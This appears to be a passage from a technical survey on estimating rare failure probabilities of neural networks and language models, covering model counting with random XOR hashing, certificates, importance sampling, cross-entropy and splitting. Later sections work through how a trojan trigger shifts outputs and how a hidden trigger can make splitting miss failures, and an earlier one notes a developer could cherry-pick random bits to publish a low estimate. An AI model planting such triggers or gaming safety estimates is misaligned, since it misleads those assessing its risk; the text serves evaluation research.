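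The reduction worked very well with exact counters. Of the 79 benchmarks that at least one of the programs could solve, a specialized weighted counter failed on 30, while an ordinary exact counter run after the reduction failed on only two. The reduction worked badly with ApproxMC, most likely because the XORs have to cover the new variables as well. If each of 100 input bits has a probability with seven binary digits, ApproxMC has to hash 700 bits, and a typical XOR contains 350 of them instead of 50.

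The same idea covers inputs whose bits depend on each other. If a program generates the inputs from fair coin flips, we can write the program into the formula and count the sequences of flips that lead to failure. All sequences are equally likely, so tilt is no longer a problem. But if the program is a language model that writes prompts, the formula has to describe that model too.

### An optimizer in place of the solver

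*Taming the Curse of Dimensionality* (Ermon, Gomes and colleagues, 2013) presents WISH, a weighted counting algorithm. The computation it needs does not grow with the tilt. WISH replaces the SAT solver with an optimizer, which finds the heaviest assignment that meets given constraints. For a tail estimate, an input's weight is its probability if the network fails on it and zero otherwise, so the optimizer searches a cell for the most probable failing input.

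WISH relies on being able to estimate the total weight from a few individual weights. Suppose eight inputs, ranked from heaviest to lightest, have weights 8, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 26. The weights at positions 1, 2, 4 and 8 are 8, 5, 3 and 1. Because weights never rise along the ranking, the third and fourth inputs together weigh at least 2 × 3 and at most 2 × 5. Similar reasoning for the other positions puts the total between 23 and 38. The upper limit is never more than twice the lower one, however unequal the weights are.

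To estimate the weight at position 2ⁱ, WISH adds i random XORs and has the optimizer find the heaviest remaining input. About one input in 2ⁱ survives the XORs, so the heaviest survivor is probably near position 2ⁱ. The median weight over many trials very likely lies between the weights at positions 2ⁱ⁻² and 2ⁱ⁺². Ermon and colleagues proved that the resulting estimate of the total weight is within a factor of 16 of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Using five copies of the formula, a trick from Stockmeyer, reduces the factor to 1.8.

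The number of optimizations grows like n ln n ln(1/δ), and the constant in the proof is large, so 100 bits and δ = 0.05 require about 330,000 optimizations. *Towards Efficient Discrete Integration via Adaptive Quantile Queries* (2019) presents AdaWISH, which skips most of these optimizations and keeps a constant-factor guarantee.

Each optimization is also hard, because the optimizer has to prove that nothing in the cell is heavier than what it found. If it stops early, WISH gives only an approximate lower bound. In experiments by Ermon and colleagues on a 642-core cluster, every optimization finished within eight hours for problems with up to 60 binary variables.

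### Each failing input has to count once

A formula's extra variables for intermediate steps are guaranteed not to change the count only if the inputs determine those variables' values. An encoding without this property can still work perfectly well for finding a failure.

Suppose a network with inputs a, b and c fails when c is true or when a and b are both true, which happens for five of the eight inputs. A programmer might introduce a variable t and write two conditions, "if t, then a and b" and "t or c". Some value of t satisfies both conditions for exactly the five failing inputs, so a SAT solver will find a failure if there is one. But the formula has six satisfying assignments, because t can be either true or false when a, b and c are all true. Projected counting ignores t and gives the correct count, five.

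The input bits of a deterministic network determine all the other bits, so ApproxMC's XORs only need to include the input bits, which keeps them short. For other formulas, it generally helps to search for a small set of bits that determines the rest. ApproxMC solved 1,211 of 1,896 benchmark formulas within 5,000 seconds each, and Tan and colleagues note that a version combining such a search with the rounding method solves 1,787.

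When a model picks its tokens at random, we must count its random bits along with the prompt bits. Otherwise a prompt counts as failing if any string of random bits leads to a failure. Model B from the first section fails one time in a million on every prompt, so projecting onto the prompt alone would count every prompt as a failure and give p = 1.

### Why upper bounds cost more than lower bounds

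Suppose a tester adds s long random XORs to a formula and finds a solution in each of five independent trials. The chance that a cell contains any solution is at most the expected number of solutions in it, |S|/2ˢ. If |S| were below 2ˢ⁻¹, each trial would have less than a 1 in 2 chance of success, and all five would have less than a 1 in 32 chance of succeeding. The tester can therefore conclude, with about 97% confidence, that |S| is at least 2ˢ⁻¹. If all t trials succeed, the confidence is 1 − 2⁻ᵗ. Gomes, Sabharwal and Selman introduced lower bounds of this kind in 2006.

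With 100 input bits and 65 XORs, five successes show that p is at least 2⁻³⁶, or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The solver only has to find solutions, which are easy to check. A timeout counts as an unsuccessful trial, so it can weaken the bound but can't make it invalid. Short XORs are acceptable because the expected number of solutions doesn't depend on their length.

Zhao and colleagues extended the argument to cases where only some trials succeed. For example, if at least half of 36 trials succeed, |S| is at least 2ˢ/4 with 95% confidence. Ermon and colleagues had earlier used success rates to estimate the number of completed Sudoku grids. After they fixed one of the nine blocks, 60% of trials with 52 XORs succeeded, which suggested at least 1.6 × 10²¹ grids. The true number is 6.7 × 10²¹. They had no guaranteed upper bound because the solver timed out when they added more XORs.

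A hard problem may allow only a lower bound. In *On Lower Bounding Minimal Model Count*, Kabir and Meel (2024) wanted to count the solutions that stop being solutions if any set of their true variables is switched to false. They found that full counting did not scale, so they computed lower bounds instead.

An upper bound requires proof that cells are empty. With long XORs, a cell expected to hold μ solutions is empty with probability at most 1/(1+μ), by a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality. If |S| were at least 2ˢ⁺², μ would be at least 4, and the probability that two independent trials both give empty cells would be at most 1/25. So proving both cells empty shows with 96% confidence that |S| is below 2ˢ⁺².

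With 100 input bits and 72 XORs, two empty cells show that p is below 2⁻²⁶, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. By the rule of three, plain sampling would need about 200 million samples without a failure for a similar bound. But each cell contains 2²⁸ inputs, or about 268 million, and the solver has to rule out all of them. Unless it can use the formula's structure to rule out many inputs at once, hashing takes more work than plain sampling.

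For an upper bound, a timeout must count as a cell that contains a solution. Short XORs make empty cells less informative because they can exclude a whole cluster of solutions at once. Zhao and colleagues derived the first useful upper bounds that hold for XORs of any length, but the bounds get looser as the XORs get shorter.

### Certificates for approximate counts

If a solver wrongly classifies a cell as empty, a dangerous model could look safe, and solvers do have bugs. Tan and colleagues found an error in how CryptoMiniSat handled XORs, which its developers' standard random tests could not detect. They also found that ApproxMC's random bits were slightly biased and that some random seeds caused an infinite loop.

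The proof in Isabelle/HOL covers the algorithm itself, separately from any individual computation, and holds for any formula and any ε up to 1. The limit on ε is one of the corrections to the earlier analysis, which used a bound that can fail for larger values.

Each computation then produces a certificate. For each of the nine runs at δ = 0.2, the certificate gives:

- the number of XORs, m
- enough solutions to show that the cell with m − 1 XORs is still too large
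- all the solutions in the cell with m XORs

Adding XORs can only remove solutions, so these lists are enough to confirm that m is right, regardless of how ApproxMC found it. A checking program tests every listed solution, and a separate tool checks a proof of unsatisfiability to confirm that the last cell has no other solutions. There is only one such proof per run, regardless of the number of input bits.

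Tan and colleagues proved that the checker accepts a wrong estimate with probability at most δ, even if the counter is faulty. Their proof assumes that the tool for unsatisfiability proofs, which includes its own formally verified checker, is correct, and that the bits used to build the XORs are random. With 100 input bits and nine runs, the XORs use about 90,000 random bits. Readers can't tell from a certificate where these bits came from, so a developer could try many sets and publish only the lowest estimate. To prevent this, someone else should draw the bits after the developer has fixed the formula.

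Certification takes a moderate amount of extra time and memory. Of the 1,211 benchmark formulas that ApproxMC could count, the version with certificates counted 1,202, and the checker confirmed 1,018 of those under the same time and memory limits. Checking took 4.6 times as long as counting on average, and most of the unconfirmed cases ran out of memory. The method doesn't yet cover sparse XORs or rounding. It also takes the formula as given, so a mistake in translating the network or the judge into logic would produce a valid certificate for the wrong formula.

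## How do importance sampling and splitting reach rare events, and how do they fail?

Importance sampling and splitting only have to run the network, so unlike hashing, they apply to networks of any size. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, chosen to make failures common. Splitting approaches failures in stages, keeping the inputs that come closest to failure and exploring around them. Unlike a solver, neither method can rule out failures among inputs it never tried, so both can miss a whole group of failures and still give a small error estimate.

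### Drawing from the wrong distribution on purpose

Let D(x) be the probability of input x under the input distribution, and let I(x) be 1 if x leads to failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability p is the sum of D(x)I(x) over all inputs. The proposal q is the distribution that importance sampling draws from, and each draw gets an importance weight

w(x) = D(x)/q(x).

An input with probability one in a million under D and one in ten under q has weight 10⁻⁵. From n independent draws x₁, …, xₙ, the estimate is

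p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ).

This is right on average because q cancels:

E[p̂] = Σ q(x) · (D(x)/q(x)) · I(x) = Σ D(x) I(x) = p.

The only condition is that q gives some probability to every failing input that can occur under D. For continuous inputs, densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums.

The relative variance of a single draw is

E_q[w²I]/p² − 1 = w̄/p − 1,

where w̄ is the average weight of a failure, taken over failures as D would produce them. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the relative standard error of p̂. Under plain sampling every weight is 1, and the formula gives 1/p − 1, as before. A proposal that makes every failure a thousand times more likely gives each one a weight of 1/1,000 and needs about a thousand times fewer draws.

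The variance is zero if every failure has a weight of exactly p, which happens when

q*(x) = D(x) I(x) / p.

This ideal proposal, q*, is D restricted to the failures, and a single draw from it would give the exact answer. But computing q* requires p, the number we are trying to find. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, calls q* perfect but unattainable. In practice, we try to get close to q* and, above all, to avoid a proposal that makes some failures much less likely than D does, because those failures get very large weights and the variance can be infinite.

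Sometimes the weights are known only up to a constant factor. The usual remedy is to divide by the sum of all the weights, but this works badly for small probabilities, because the weights of harmless draws then affect the estimate too. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) reports a test case with a probability of 1%. A good proposal cut the mean squared error to about a thirty-sixth of plain sampling's, but normalizing the weights raised it to 1.7 times plain sampling's. Even the best possible proposal can't bring the relative variance of a normalized estimate much below 4 per draw, so a 10% error takes at least about 400 draws.

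### A one-in-a-billion event from 700 draws

Suppose the input is a single number from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the network fails when the number exceeds 6. The exact probability of failure is 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰.

For the proposal, we use the same bell curve centered at 6. The weight is the ratio of the two densities:

w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−6)²/2) = e^(18−6x).

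About half of the draws exceed 6, and each of these has a weight of at most e⁻¹⁸, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. With Z standing for a standard normal number, the second moment works out exactly:

E_q[w²I] = e³⁶ · Pr[Z > 12] ≈ 7.66 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Dividing the second moment by p² gives 7.87, and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 6.87 for one draw. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires 6.87/0.01, or about 690 draws. Plain sampling requires 10¹¹, about 150 million times as many.

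Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a far rarer event without many more draws. If the network fails only above 12, p is 1.8 × 10⁻³³, and a proposal centered at 12 reaches 10% error with about 1,400 draws.

L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues set out formal standards for this behavior in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*. An estimator has bounded relative error if, for a fixed number of draws, its relative standard error stays below some constant as p goes to zero. Plain sampling fails this test because its relative error grows like 1/√p. The shifted bell curve narrowly fails it because its relative variance grows in proportion to the threshold. It does meet a weaker standard, logarithmic efficiency, which requires only that the relative variance grow more slowly than any power of 1/p.

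Even this weaker standard is hard to reach in practice, so *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) studies how estimators behave when the proposal isn't optimal. An estimator that meets either standard can still give a bad confidence interval, because the tester has to estimate the variance from the same draws, and L'Ecuyer and colleagues point out that the variance is often harder to estimate than p.

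### Learning a proposal from easier events

It is obvious where to center the proposal in one dimension, but usually not when there are many input variables. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the late 1990s, automates the search for a good proposal. It requires a family of distributions to choose from and a score S(x) that measures how close an input x comes to failing, where failure means S(x) ≥ γ.

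The method measures closeness to the ideal proposal by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions a and b this is

KL(a‖b) = Σ a(x) ln(a(x)/b(x)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(a‖b) between distributions a and b is the average of log(a(x)/b(x)) over draws x from a. It is zero only when a and b are the same, and it generally differs from KL(b‖a).

The method picks the q in the family that minimizes KL(q*‖q). Since q* is D restricted to failures, this amounts to fitting q to the failures by maximum likelihood. For bell curves with standard deviation 1, the best center is the average failing input, which is 6.16 in the example above. A proposal centered there also needs about 690 draws.

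But fitting a distribution to failures requires failures, which the tester doesn't have yet. The cross-entropy method therefore works up to them through easier events:

1. Draw perhaps 1,000 inputs from the current proposal, starting with D itself.
2. Set a temporary threshold at the score that the top 10% of the inputs reach, or at γ if that is lower.
3. Refit the proposal to the inputs above the threshold, using importance weights so that the fit reflects how often D would produce each of them.
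4. Repeat until the threshold reaches γ, then draw a larger, fresh sample for the estimate.

de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, give an example with a small network of five links of random length. They wanted the probability that the shortest route across it is at least 2. The temporary thresholds rose from 0.58 to 1.03, 1.50, 1.92 and finally 2. A final sample of 100,000 gave an estimate of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of about 3%. Plain sampling needed 100 million draws to do equally well, and about 2,000 times as much computing time. Angell and colleagues use a version of the method to choose among proposals for a language model.

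### The exponential of a KL divergence

The KL divergence also says roughly how many draws a given proposal needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that for a rare event the necessary and sufficient number is about

n ≈ e^L, where L = KL(q*‖q),

provided that the logarithm of q*(x)/q(x) stays close to its average L for most failures. If it typically strays from L by an amount s, the required n lies somewhere between e^L divided by, and e^L multiplied by, a factor that is exponential in s.

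For plain sampling, q is D itself, so L is ln(1/p) and e^L is 1/p. For the bell curve centered at 6, L is 1.79 and e^L is about 6, but six draws are too few for 10% accuracy. The theorem gives the scale at which the estimate starts to settle, and its constants are far too large for planning an experiment. Owen calculated that guaranteeing 95% confidence through one of these theorems takes 6.55 × 10¹² times e^L draws.

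The required sample size grows exponentially with the divergence between the proposal and the ideal distribution, and divergences add across independent parts of an input. For an input with a thousand such parts, a divergence of 0.01 per part multiplies the required sample size by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A divergence of 0.1 per part multiplies it by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³.

One of Chatterjee and Diaconis' examples contains numerical errors that make importance sampling look much worse than it is. They estimate the chance of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, using a proposal that tosses a coin with a 90% chance of heads. The probability is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, not about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ as they state. L is about 1.65 and e^L is about 5, so this proposal does as well as the shifted bell curve, and the required sample size is far below the 10²⁸ or so that they give.

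### A second way to fail

Now suppose the network also fails when the input is below −6.1. This region has probability 5.30 × 10⁻¹⁰, which raises the true p to 1.52 × 10⁻⁹. A tester who doesn't know about the region would keep the proposal centered at 6. Each draw then has a 5 × 10⁻³⁴ chance of falling below −6.1, so in practice none will. The estimate settles near 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ and misses 35% of the true p.

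The confidence interval does not reveal this error, and more draws only narrow it around the wrong value. With 10,000 draws, a typical 95% interval runs from 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 10.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. With a million, it runs from about 9.82 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 9.92 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The estimator is still unbiased. About once in 2 × 10³³ draws, an input lands in the second region and gets a weight of around 10²⁴, which makes up the shortfall on average. The true relative variance of one draw is 8.6 × 10³², so reducing the relative error to 10% would take almost 10³⁵ draws, compared with 6.6 × 10¹⁰ for plain sampling. But the tester estimates this variance from the draws already made, none of which are in the second region, and gets about 6.9.

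The 35% error is mild only because the second region is less likely than the first. If the second region began at −5, the sampler's estimate would still be 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰, which would miss 99.7% of the total and be too low by a factor of about 290.

Failures of this kind also occur with proposals that follow standard theory. Large deviations theory, which studies how very improbable events are most likely to happen, suggests centering the proposal on the most likely way for the rare event to occur. *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) gives cases in which this approach does worse than plain sampling. In some, the variance grows as the event gets rarer, and in others it is infinite. In all of these cases, the rare event can happen in more than one way.

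The cross-entropy method can have the same problem, because it fits the proposal to whatever failures it has found. Owen ran it on two independent standard normal numbers, counting it as a failure when the larger exceeded 6. There are two equally likely failure regions, one for each number. Over ten rounds of 1,000 draws, the center of the proposal moved toward one region, and the final estimate was about half the true value.

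The e^L rule breaks down here too. The logarithm of q*(x)/q(x) averages 1.4 for the 65% of failures above 6 and 75.8 for the other 35%. The overall average L is 27.4, so the rule gives about 8 × 10¹¹ draws. That is too few by a factor of about 10²¹, because the logarithm is nowhere near its average for any failure. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found an exact condition that covers such cases: the estimate converges to p, in relative terms, if and only if n becomes large compared with q*(x)/q(x) for all but a vanishing share of failures. In the example, about a third of the failures have a ratio of around 10³³, so n has to be larger than that.

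Beh and colleagues' condition is the right one, but a tester can't check it without knowing what the failures look like under D. Draws from q show only the failures that q makes likely.

### What effective sample size can detect

The most common diagnostic for importance sampling is the effective sample size,

nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

nₑ equals n when all n weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest. For a tail estimate, it makes sense to compute nₑ from only the failing draws, since the others contribute nothing to p̂. With 10,000 draws from the bell curve centered at 6, nₑ is then about 10,000/7.87, or 1,270. The formula relies on several approximations, which Elvira (2018) lists. One is that the weights are fixed numbers unrelated to the outcomes, which isn't true.

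The effective sample size, nₑ, does detect proposals with very uneven weights. Owen estimates the probability that a software project of ten tasks with random durations, which takes 18 days on average, will take more than 70. His first proposal made every task four times as long. With 10,000 draws, nₑ was only 4.9, and one draw carried 43% of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 draws, nₑ was 7,470, and the estimated probability was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of about 1%.

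In the example with two failure regions, nₑ is about 1,270 for 10,000 draws whether or not the second region exists, because the formula uses only the weights of drawn inputs and none were drawn from that region.

The estimated variance has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every problem, at which the estimated variance is very likely to be below the tolerance. A low estimated variance therefore can't be a valid test of convergence, because some problems need far more draws than others. The sample size in the proof is extremely large, but the effect is easy to produce. When they used fair coin tosses to estimate a quantity for a coin with a 70% chance of heads, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, even where the actual error was large.

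They propose instead measuring the largest weight as a share of the sum of all the weights, averaged over repeated samples. This detected the problem in the coin example, but they also give a case where it fails, which closely resembles the second failure region. The proposal distribution picks a number from 1 to N uniformly, while the target distribution picks N about half the time. Every number except N has a weight of one half, so the sampled weights are all equal until N is drawn.

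Averaging the weights of all the draws, failing or not, takes little computation and does account for the unseen part of the distribution. The expected average is 1, since Σ q(x) · D(x)/q(x) = Σ D(x). With 10,000 draws from the bell curve centered at 6, the average is typically only a few hundredths, which means that the draws represent only a few percent of the original distribution. But the average is just as low when there is no second failure region and the estimate is fine, because it measures how much of D the sample missed, not whether that part contains failures.

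### Mixtures that keep the original distribution

Hesterberg's remedy for huge weights is to take some of the draws from the original distribution. The proposal becomes a defensive mixture,

q_λ(x) = λD(x) + (1 − λ)q(x).

Since q_λ(x) is at least λD(x), no weight can exceed 1/λ, which is 10 when λ = 0.1. For a small probability, the variance is at most about 1/λ times that of plain sampling, however bad q is. Because the weights have a known limit, we can also compute confidence bounds without assuming anything about the variance. Hesterberg generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5, choosing higher values when he trusts q less.

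If the tester knows or suspects several ways to fail, the mixture can include a component for each. Owen mentions a study of the electrical grid with about 5,000 ways to fail. Chan and Lai (2007), in *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities*, proved that suitable mixtures restore logarithmic efficiency in the kind of problem Glasserman and Wang had raised. The table gives the number of draws needed for a 10% relative standard error in the bell-curve example.

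| Proposal | Failure above 6 only | Failure above 6 or below −6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The original distribution | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 6.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Bell curve centered at 6 | 690 | 9 × 10³⁴ |
| 10% original, 90% centered at 6 | 770 | 2.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Half centered at 6, half at −6.1 | 1,470 | 760 |

The defensive mixture has little downside when q is good and prevents severe failure when it isn't, but it doesn't find the second region in any reasonable time. Of 10,000 draws, about 1,000 come from the original distribution, and the chance that any of them falls below −6.1 is about one in 1.9 million. In almost every run, the tester would get the same narrow interval around the same wrong number. Only the last mixture in the table solves the problem, and it requires the tester to know where the second region is.

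For text, the bound on an answer's weight depends on whether the models are mixed at every token or once per answer. Angell and colleagues mix the original model with an unsafe version of it at every token, giving the original model a share α. This bounds the weight of each token by 1/α, but the weight of an answer is the product of its tokens' weights. With α = 0.5 and 100 tokens, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. To keep the weight of the whole answer below 2, the tester would have to flip a coin before the first token to choose which model generates the answer, and calculate the answer's probability under both models.

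### Reaching failures level by level

Splitting uses a score, like the cross-entropy method, but needs no proposal. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. For levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where a score of L_K or more means failure,

p = Pr[S ≥ L₁] · Pr[S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁] · … · Pr[S ≥ L_K | S ≥ L_(K−1)].

Nine factors of 0.1 make 10⁻⁹, and a thousand samples are plenty for estimating a probability of 0.1. The difficulty is to get samples from the conditional distributions. The version that Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe works as follows:

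1. Draw 1,000 inputs from D, called particles, and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top 10% reach, and record the fraction of particles at or above it.
3. Discard the particles below the level, and refill the population with copies of the survivors.
4. Move each particle around at random, without letting it fall below the level, so that the copies spread out.
5. Repeat until the level reaches the failure threshold, then multiply the recorded fractions.

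The moves in the fourth step come from a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. The chain proposes a change to the particle, then accepts or rejects it by a rule that preserves the distribution D restricted to inputs above the level. If all inputs are equally likely and each change is as likely to be proposed as its reverse, the rule is to accept every change that stays above the level. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a move suited to text, though as part of importance sampling. The move cuts a completion at some point, has a model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result.

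If the levels are fixed in advance, the product of the fractions is an unbiased estimate of p, provided that the initial particles come from D, each survivor gets the same number of copies on average, and the moves preserve the conditional distribution. The copies don't have to become independent. For algorithms that pick their levels from the particles' own scores, Parulekar and Liu cite a proof that the estimate is unbiased in an idealized version, where the replacements are in effect independent draws from the conditional distribution. With real Markov chains, the estimate can be biased, but the bias normally shrinks as the number of particles grows.

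In the ideal case, a fraction of 0.1 estimated from 1,000 independent particles has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. The small relative variances of independent factors approximately add, so nine levels give 0.081 and a relative standard error of about 28%. Plain sampling needs 12 billion draws to match this at p = 10⁻⁹.

Reducing the error to 10% takes 8,100 particles per level, or about 73,000 in total. At p = 10⁻¹⁸ there are 18 levels, each of which needs twice as many particles, so the total is only four times as large. The total grows with the square of the logarithm of 1/p, whereas the number of samples needed for plain sampling grows with 1/p.

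These totals leave out the moves, each of which requires another network evaluation. With 20 moves per particle after each of the first eight levels, the run with 1,000 particles takes about 161,000 network evaluations, far more than the 690 draws from the shifted bell curve. But splitting can be used without knowing where the failures are, which is why researchers have applied it to image classifiers.

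### Stuck chains and misleading scores

After each level, the 1,000 particles consist of ten copies of each of about 100 survivors. If the chain mixes slowly, particles stay close to where they started, so the copies remain nearly identical. If the 1,000 particles give only as much information as 100 independent ones from the second level on, the relative standard error rises from 28% to about 100%.

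In the extreme case, no particle ever moves, so every particle is a copy of one of the original 1,000. With fixed levels and equal numbers of copies, the product of the fractions then equals the share of the original particles that were failures, so splitting gives the same estimate as plain sampling with 1,000 draws. This estimate is still unbiased, but at p = 10⁻⁹ it is zero in all but one run in a million.

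Mixing also tends to get harder at higher levels, because the allowed region shrinks and more of the proposed changes fall outside it. Smaller changes are accepted more often but take longer to spread the particles out. The region may also break up into islands that small moves can't cross between. This does no harm if particles reached every island at an early level, when the islands were still connected or at least easy to hit. But if an island holds only a few particles, they can all disappear by chance in one round of copying, and no later move will bring them back.

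Whether splitting finds both failure regions of the bell curve depends on the score. Let the score be x or −x − 0.1, whichever is larger, so that both regions begin at a score of 6. About half of the original particles are on each side of zero, and each group moves toward the region on its side. At the end, about 35% of the particles are below −6.1, which is the correct share. Splitting succeeds here where the shifted bell curve failed, because its first step samples from D and the score increases toward both regions.

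A judge that returns only "harmful" or "harmless" provides no levels, so the tester has to find a score that rises gradually, and that score may be a poor guide. Suppose the score is x, except that it jumps above 6 when x is below −6.1, as it might for a network that behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears. The inputs near the trigger have the lowest scores, so splitting discards them at the first level. The remaining samples then climb steadily to the region above 6, and the resulting estimate is about 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which again misses 35% of the total.

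The usual way to measure the error of splitting is to repeat the run, but that wouldn't help here, because almost all the runs would scatter around the same wrong value. If the levels are fixed, the estimate is still unbiased in theory, because about one run in 1.9 million would start with a particle that already sets off the trigger, and that run would estimate p at around one in a thousand.

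## What have both approaches achieved on small neural networks?

Model counters have estimated failure probabilities, with guarantees, for networks of up to about 50,000 parameters. Splitting has given estimates without guarantees for an image classifier with about two million parameters. But most of the failures that researchers counted were common enough to estimate by plain sampling, and the smallest probabilities from splitting have no independent check.

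### How a neuron becomes a formula

A binarized neural network is easier to translate into logic than an ordinary one because its weights and neuron outputs can only be +1 or −1. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) introduced NPAQ, a program that turns such a network and a failure condition into a formula and passes it to ApproxMC.

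Their worked example starts with a neuron that has three inputs, each with weight +1. The neuron adds its inputs, applies a scaling and a shift learned in training, and outputs +1 if the result is at least zero. With the example's numbers, the condition is

0.8 · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.63) + 2 ≥ 0,

which simplifies to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ −0.87. Three values of ±1 can only add up to −3, −1, 1 or 3, so the neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least two inputs are +1. Writing +1 as the bit 1 and −1 as the bit 0, and calling the bits a, b and c, the condition is "at least two of a, b and c are 1". Every neuron reduces to a threshold like this one. A weight of −1 means that the neuron counts that bit when it is 0. The decimal parameters disappear, and nothing about the neuron's behavior changes.

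The full example has four more hidden neurons, each of which outputs 0 for a single input (010, 100, 001 and 110), and an output neuron that outputs 1 only when all five hidden neurons do. The network therefore outputs 1 for 011, 101 and 111. An attacker might want the output to be 0 whenever c is 1. This is a tiny version of a trojan, a hidden behavior that a trigger in the input sets off. In the original network, 001 is the only one of the four inputs with c = 1 that gives 0. If the attacker disconnects b from the first neuron, so that it outputs 1 only when a and c are both 1, then 011 gives 0 as well. The number of inputs with c = 1 that give 0 rises from one to two, so the attack works on half of the triggered inputs instead of a quarter.

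NPAQ writes each threshold as clauses that describe a sorting circuit. To require that a and c are both 1, the circuit sorts the two bits and the formula requires the smaller one to be 1. The larger one must then also be 1, but the compact encoding lets its variable be 0 or 1, so the single valid setting of a and c has two satisfying assignments. An ordinary count would be double the correct number.

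Baluta and colleagues' remedy is a property they call equi-witnessability, which an encoding has if it meets two conditions:

- Every assignment that satisfies the original condition extends to at least one satisfying assignment of the encoding.
- Every satisfying assignment of the encoding, restricted to the original variables, satisfies the original condition.

Projected counting then gives the exact count. Without the second condition, the clauses could let a hidden neuron be 0 even when its threshold is met, and a solver could find "failures" that the real network never produces.

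Baluta and colleagues proved that joining encodings with "and" preserves this property, as long as the encodings share only original variables. NPAQ can therefore encode the neurons one at a time, and the formula grows in proportion to the network's size.

They also proved that exact counting for binarized networks is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as #SAT. The proof turns any formula made of clauses into a network with one hidden neuron per clause. Each hidden neuron outputs 1 if at least one of its clause's alternatives is true, and the output neuron outputs 1 only if all the hidden neurons do. The network therefore outputs 1 for exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula, so a fast way to count those inputs would also solve #SAT quickly. The proof needs only one hidden layer, so restricting the method to shallow networks wouldn't make exact counting easy.

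### What NPAQ counted

Baluta and colleagues trained 84 networks with one to three hidden layers and between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. Some classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, shrunk to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels, and others predicted income from 66 bits of census data. The researchers wrote 1,056 formulas about these networks and ran NPAQ on them with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. It finished 1,025 (97.1%) within the limit of 24 hours per formula. Encoding a network took at most a minute, but the formulas had up to 3.5 million variables, roughly 70 for each parameter of the largest network. That network accounted for 27 of the 31 timeouts.

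Of the 1,056 formulas, 960 concern robustness. Each is used to count the ways of flipping a few pixels of a given image that make the network misclassify it. Of these 960 formulas, 600 cover only 5,051 inputs each, the number of ways to flip at most two of 100 pixels. The largest cover the 75 million ways to flip exactly five. A modern graphics card should be able to run the network on all of these inputs in seconds, which would give an exact count. NPAQ timed out on 17 of the 30 images when it counted five-pixel changes for the largest network.

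The other 96 formulas cover far too many inputs for that, up to 2⁹⁶ for trojans and 2⁶⁶ for the census networks, which were tested for whether changing a person's recorded sex, race or marital status would change the prediction. But the measured trojan success rates ran from 0.15% to 70%. Even at 0.15%, about 3,300 random inputs contain five successes on average, which is enough for an estimate as good as NPAQ promises. Baluta and colleagues rightly reject plain sampling for rare events, but few of their examples are rare. They found that the share of inputs satisfying a formula had little effect on solving time, which fits the theory but is weak evidence about probabilities like 10⁻⁹.

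The trojan experiment also shows how much a failure probability depends on the input distribution. In one network, the trigger worked on 77.7% of the test images containing it but on only 0.19% of all possible pixel patterns containing it. Almost all of the 2⁹⁶ patterns look like random noise, and NPAQ gives each the same weight as a real digit. Baluta and colleagues left weighted counting to future work.

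### An exact count as a check

A second way to count failures uses a binary decision diagram, a graph in which each node checks one input bit and the bit's value determines which of two arrows to follow, until the path ends at "yes" or "no". Merging parts that lead to the same outcomes can make the graph much smaller than the list of inputs. For the threshold "at least k of n bits are 1", the graph only has to track how many ones have come up so far, so about k(n − k) nodes are enough. One pass through a finished graph gives the exact count.

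*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) combined such graphs, neuron by neuron, into graphs for whole binarized networks. Covering every possible input was practical only for very small networks. A network with 36 input bits took three hours and 153 million nodes, and one with 64 didn't finish in eight hours. The method did much better on inputs close to a given image. One network had 784 input pixels, and there are about 3 × 10¹⁴ ways to flip at most six of them. For eight of ten test images, BDD4BNN proved that none of these changes caused a misclassification, taking from about 30 seconds to just over three hours per image. Random sampling can't match this, since it would need about 10¹⁵ draws without a misclassification just to show that p is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

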